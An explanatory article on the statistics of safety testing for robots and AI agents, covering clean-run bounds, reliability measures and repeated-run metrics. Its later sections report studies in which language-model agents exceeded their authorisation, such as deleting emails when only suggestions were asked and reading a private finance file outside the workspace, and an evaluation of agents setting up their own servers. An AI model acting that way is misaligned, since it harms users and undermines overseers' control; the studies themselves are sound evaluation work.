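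The longest run without a violation helps a site manager judge how often to expect trouble, but it is easy to misuse. If a robot crosses the walkway in 1% of episodes, the longest clean run in a record of 1,000 episodes will average about 290 episodes. A vendor who presented only that run would make the robot look safer than it is. A clean run counts as a test only if the team chose its start and length beforehand.

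### How many clean episodes are enough

If a policy commits a violation in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A clean record of 300 episodes therefore supports only the claim that the violation rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n.

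| Rate to rule out | Episodes needed with no violation | Episodes needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

One robot working two shifts a day would need 41 years to complete 30,000 shifts, while a fleet of 100 would need five months. Doctors face the same problem with complications that no patient has had yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who recommend reporting an upper limit on the probability of such complications.

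A good policy can easily fail a test that allows no violations. If its true violation rate is 1 in 1,000, it still has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 300 episodes. Making a small change and retesting after each failure gives a worse policy more chances to pass by luck. If the true rate is 1% and the changes have no effect, the policy has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The longer test in the last column of the table is a better way to allow for bad luck, provided the team chooses it before testing starts.

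Updating the policy also restarts the count of episodes, because the earlier episodes tested a different policy. A robot that keeps learning while it works may therefore never complete a long enough test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose we don't know whether a language model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts would find no harmful answers 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower rate. A clean result is therefore only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

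A test that provokes failures can be much more informative. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure makes an unsafe system fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so a safe system is nine times as likely to pass a single test. In the warehouse, the test might block the main aisle so that the shortest way round leads across the walkway. Staged tests are good at exposing a bad policy, but they don't measure how often the robot will cross the walkway on an ordinary shift.

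### When the test differs from use

All these calculations assume that the test episodes are independent and resemble those the robot will face in use. Suppose the team runs ten episodes a day for 30 days, and the robot slides onto the walkway only when the floor is wet. Episodes on the same day share the same weather, so the 300 episodes amount to only about 30 independent tests. If the robot never slides onto the walkway in any of them, the team can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of days are dangerous.

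The same clean record can support very different claims, depending on facts the test didn't cover. Developers sometimes check whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers, by starting it at each stage in turn. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. Counting each try at a single stage as one attempt, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* how many attempts the agent can make once deployed before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps its progress after a failure.

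The difference arises because the success rate at a stage could still be several per cent even after ten failures there. An agent that starts over each time has to succeed four times in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in use than in the test, which they note the test can't check.

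A detector that misses violations makes a policy look safer than it is. If the walkway sensor detects only half the crossings, 300 episodes without an alarm support a rate below about 2%, not 1%. If it never detects crossings behind a pallet, those episodes put no limit on how often such crossings happen. The team can check the sensor by pushing a cart across the walkway at different places and counting the alarms. Even if 50 out of 50 crossings set off the alarm, the miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

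### Four kinds of spread

Dependable performance needs other tests, one for each source of variation. Chan and colleagues measure dispersion, usually with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results), and risk, with the CVaR. Their measures cover three of the four rows below. The row for changed conditions uses simple comparisons instead.

| What varies | What to run | Measure of spread | Measure of the worst cases |
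|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | One frozen policy, many times | Interquartile range of returns | CVaR of returns |
| Conditions | The same frozen policy in each condition | Difference from normal conditions | Return in the worst condition |
| Versions | Each successive version on the same test | Interquartile range of the changes | CVaR of the falls in return |
| Training runs | The same recipe with different seeds | Interquartile range of final returns | CVaR of final returns |

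To compare successive versions of a policy, Chan and colleagues measure the spread of the changes in return between versions rather than the spread of the returns, so steady improvement doesn't count as instability. They also look for falls from one version to the next and for drawdown, which is the gap between the current return and the best so far. If five monthly versions of the robot's policy have returns of 80, 90, 85, 70 and 88, the largest fall between consecutive versions is 15 points and the largest drawdown is 20. Drawdown catches a decline that happens in several small steps, each of which might look acceptable to whoever approves it. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) uses the CVaR of drawdown to judge whether, during a training run, an algorithm suddenly forgets what it has learned.

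In their main experiment, Chan and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 30 times on several simulated control tasks, then ran every final policy 30 times. SAC and TD3 had the highest median performance during training. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training, but both ranked fairly low for the reliability of their final policies. A buyer who chose either one for its median performance would therefore have got less reliable policies than some of the other algorithms produced. These results are rankings, so they don't show whether the differences would matter in a warehouse.

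*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies these measures to agents that defend computer networks, and assesses reliability during training separately from the risk of a bad episode after training.

### Five training runs and two decisions

Suppose a team trains the same kind of policy five times with different seeds, and the policies score 90, 90, 90, 90 and 10. The mean is 74. The median is 90 and the interquartile range is 0, so neither reflects the failed run. The CVaR over the worst fifth is 10, which is the failed run's score.

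A company that retrains its robots every month and deploys each resulting policy should look at the mean and the failed run. It can expect an average score of about 74 and a useless policy roughly one month in five. That failure rate is very uncertain, because one failure in five runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. If 30 training runs had all succeeded (Chan and colleagues used 30 for each task), the company could rule out a failure rate above about 10%.

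A buyer who will deploy one of these policies without retraining it needs that policy's own score, not the mean or median of the five. If that score is 90, the failed run doesn't affect the buyer. The buyer should still test the policy again on new episodes, especially if the seller picked it as the best of many.

Testing can also protect the company that retrains. If it tests each new policy and rejects the failures, a bad run means another round of training instead of a month of missed deliveries. If the true failure rate is one in five, the company would need an average of 1.25 training runs for each usable policy.

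Four policies that each score 90 may still differ in how often they cross the walkway, so the company also needs to repeat the test for violations after each retraining.

### Counting both kinds of failure in the same episodes

A robot that never leaves its charger passes even a 30,000-episode test for violations. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that this robot would fail, because an episode counts as a failure if the agent doesn't complete the task or if its total cost exceeds a limit. The tester needs only the policy's actions, so a vendor can keep the program secret.

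They ran each policy for 10,000 episodes on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 100 per episode. A policy passed if the upper limit on its overall failure rate was at most 5%, at 90% confidence. Two of the 12 policies passed. The table shows four of the 12.

| Robot and training algorithm | Task failures | Cost above the limit | Either failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | Fail |
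| Four-legged robot, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | Pass |
| Car, PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | Fail |
| Car, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | Fail |

The first policy would have looked excellent in a test of task performance, although it broke the cost limit in nearly every episode. The last policy would have passed separate tests for the task and for cost, but it failed overall because the two kinds of failure mostly happened in different episodes, which put the upper limit on their combined rate at 5.1%.

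The combined rate is useful for making a decision but poor for diagnosing problems. When GS and colleagues added a little noise to the car's sensors, task failures under the PPO policy rose from 0% to 70%, while the share of episodes above the cost limit fell from 19.5% to 14.6%. The car probably ran into fewer dangers because it got less done, but an engineer who saw only the violation rates would think that noise made the policy safer. With a PPO policy trained under a cost limit, the same noise raised both task failures, from 10% to 83%, and cost violations, from 3.7% to 18.5%.

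The failure rates are well supported, but the guarantees about return are weak. On a navigation task, one policy averaged a return of 26 over 10,000 episodes with slight noise, yet Hoeffding's bound guaranteed only that its expected return was above −274. GS and colleagues also trained each algorithm once per task, so the results describe 12 particular policies and don't show which algorithm is safer.

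### Repeated runs of language-model agents

Language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out written instructions, need the same separation. Benchmarks usually report how often an agent succeeds, and often run each task only once. A stricter measure, called pass^k, is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests automated reviews of contracts, gives the usual estimate for n runs with c successes:

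pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and the result is averaged over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, pass^1 is 80%, pass^2 is 6/10 = 60% and pass^3 is 4/10 = 40%.

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that doesn't depend on success. They ran 165 tasks from a general-assistant benchmark and 26 from a simulated airline's customer service, five times each. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, as when an agent gives a customer the wrong refund in every run.

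In these tests, rewording an instruction caused more trouble than tool timeouts or errors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify violations, and they acknowledge that its judgements may be unreliable.

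The test tasks can contain errors too. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, nearly all agents scored better on safety and on predicting their own success, although the agents hadn't changed.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that success and harm need separate measurements. They built 286 tasks from documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised, such as deleting emails when the user had only asked for suggestions. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. One judge decided whether the agent completed the task, and another decided whether it took any action on the task's list of unauthorised actions.

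The agents completed 92.2% of the tasks and overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. Across the 24 combinations, the two rates had a correlation of zero. GLM 5.3 completed 94.8% of its tasks but overstepped more often than any other model. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash both overstepped and failed to complete its task. It read a private finance file outside its workspace while looking for a sales target, and ran out of steps before finding the answer.

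Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. The agents completed the task without overstepping in 75.7% of single runs, but did so in all three runs for only 63.6% of the agent–task pairs. If failures were random, the second figure would be about 43%, so the agents tended to fail on the same tasks each time. This makes the failures easier to find and fix, but a user with one of those tasks can't solve the problem by trying again.

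A human checked 100 of the runs and agreed with the judge's verdict on overstepping in 97. The judge is accurate enough to estimate a rate near 19%, but with errors in a few runs out of a hundred, it is too inaccurate to certify a rate of 1 in 1,000. It also checked only for actions on the list, so the true rate of overstepping may be higher.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the score doesn't measure what matters. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 50 clinical tasks, such as ordering a laboratory test or a medicine, and ran each task five times with identical inputs at each of two randomness settings. With the larger model at the more random setting, the agent placed at least one order on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of them it placed no order in some runs, and on 28 it recorded a different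 value, dose or test. Yet on 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing mark, so the scores didn't show these differences.

The benchmark also never sent the orders to the record system. It returned a success message to the agent for each readable order, including some that the real system would have rejected. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that their rates don't generalise to other models, and the two they tested were far smaller than the leading ones. But the scoring flaw would affect a large model too.

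An agent can behave consistently and still cause harm. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests agents on office tasks where the material they can see doesn't mention the rule they are about to break. When the researchers repeated 120 cases with some of the models, behaviour was the same in 95% to 100% of comparisons, and the number of violations hardly changed. A consistency test alone would have given these agents a nearly perfect score despite the violations.

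### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "It breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of episodes" | 299 independent clean episodes in realistic conditions, and a detector that staff have checked with staged violations |
| "It breaks the rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes" | About 30,000 such episodes, or a proof from a model that engineers have compared with the real system |
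| "It is safe while it learns" | A complete record of violations on the real system, from the first episode |
| "Its violations are minor" | A severity for every violation, with the worst described in full |
| "Its results are steady" | Many episodes of the frozen policy, with the spread and the CVaR of the return |
| "It copes with changed conditions" | Separate results for each condition and for likely combinations |
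| "Updates don't make it worse" | The return of every version on the same test, compared with the previous version and the best so far |
| "Our training method is dependable" | Final returns from many seeds, including the failed runs |
| "It does the job without causing harm" | The share of episodes with either kind of failure, and the rate of each kind |
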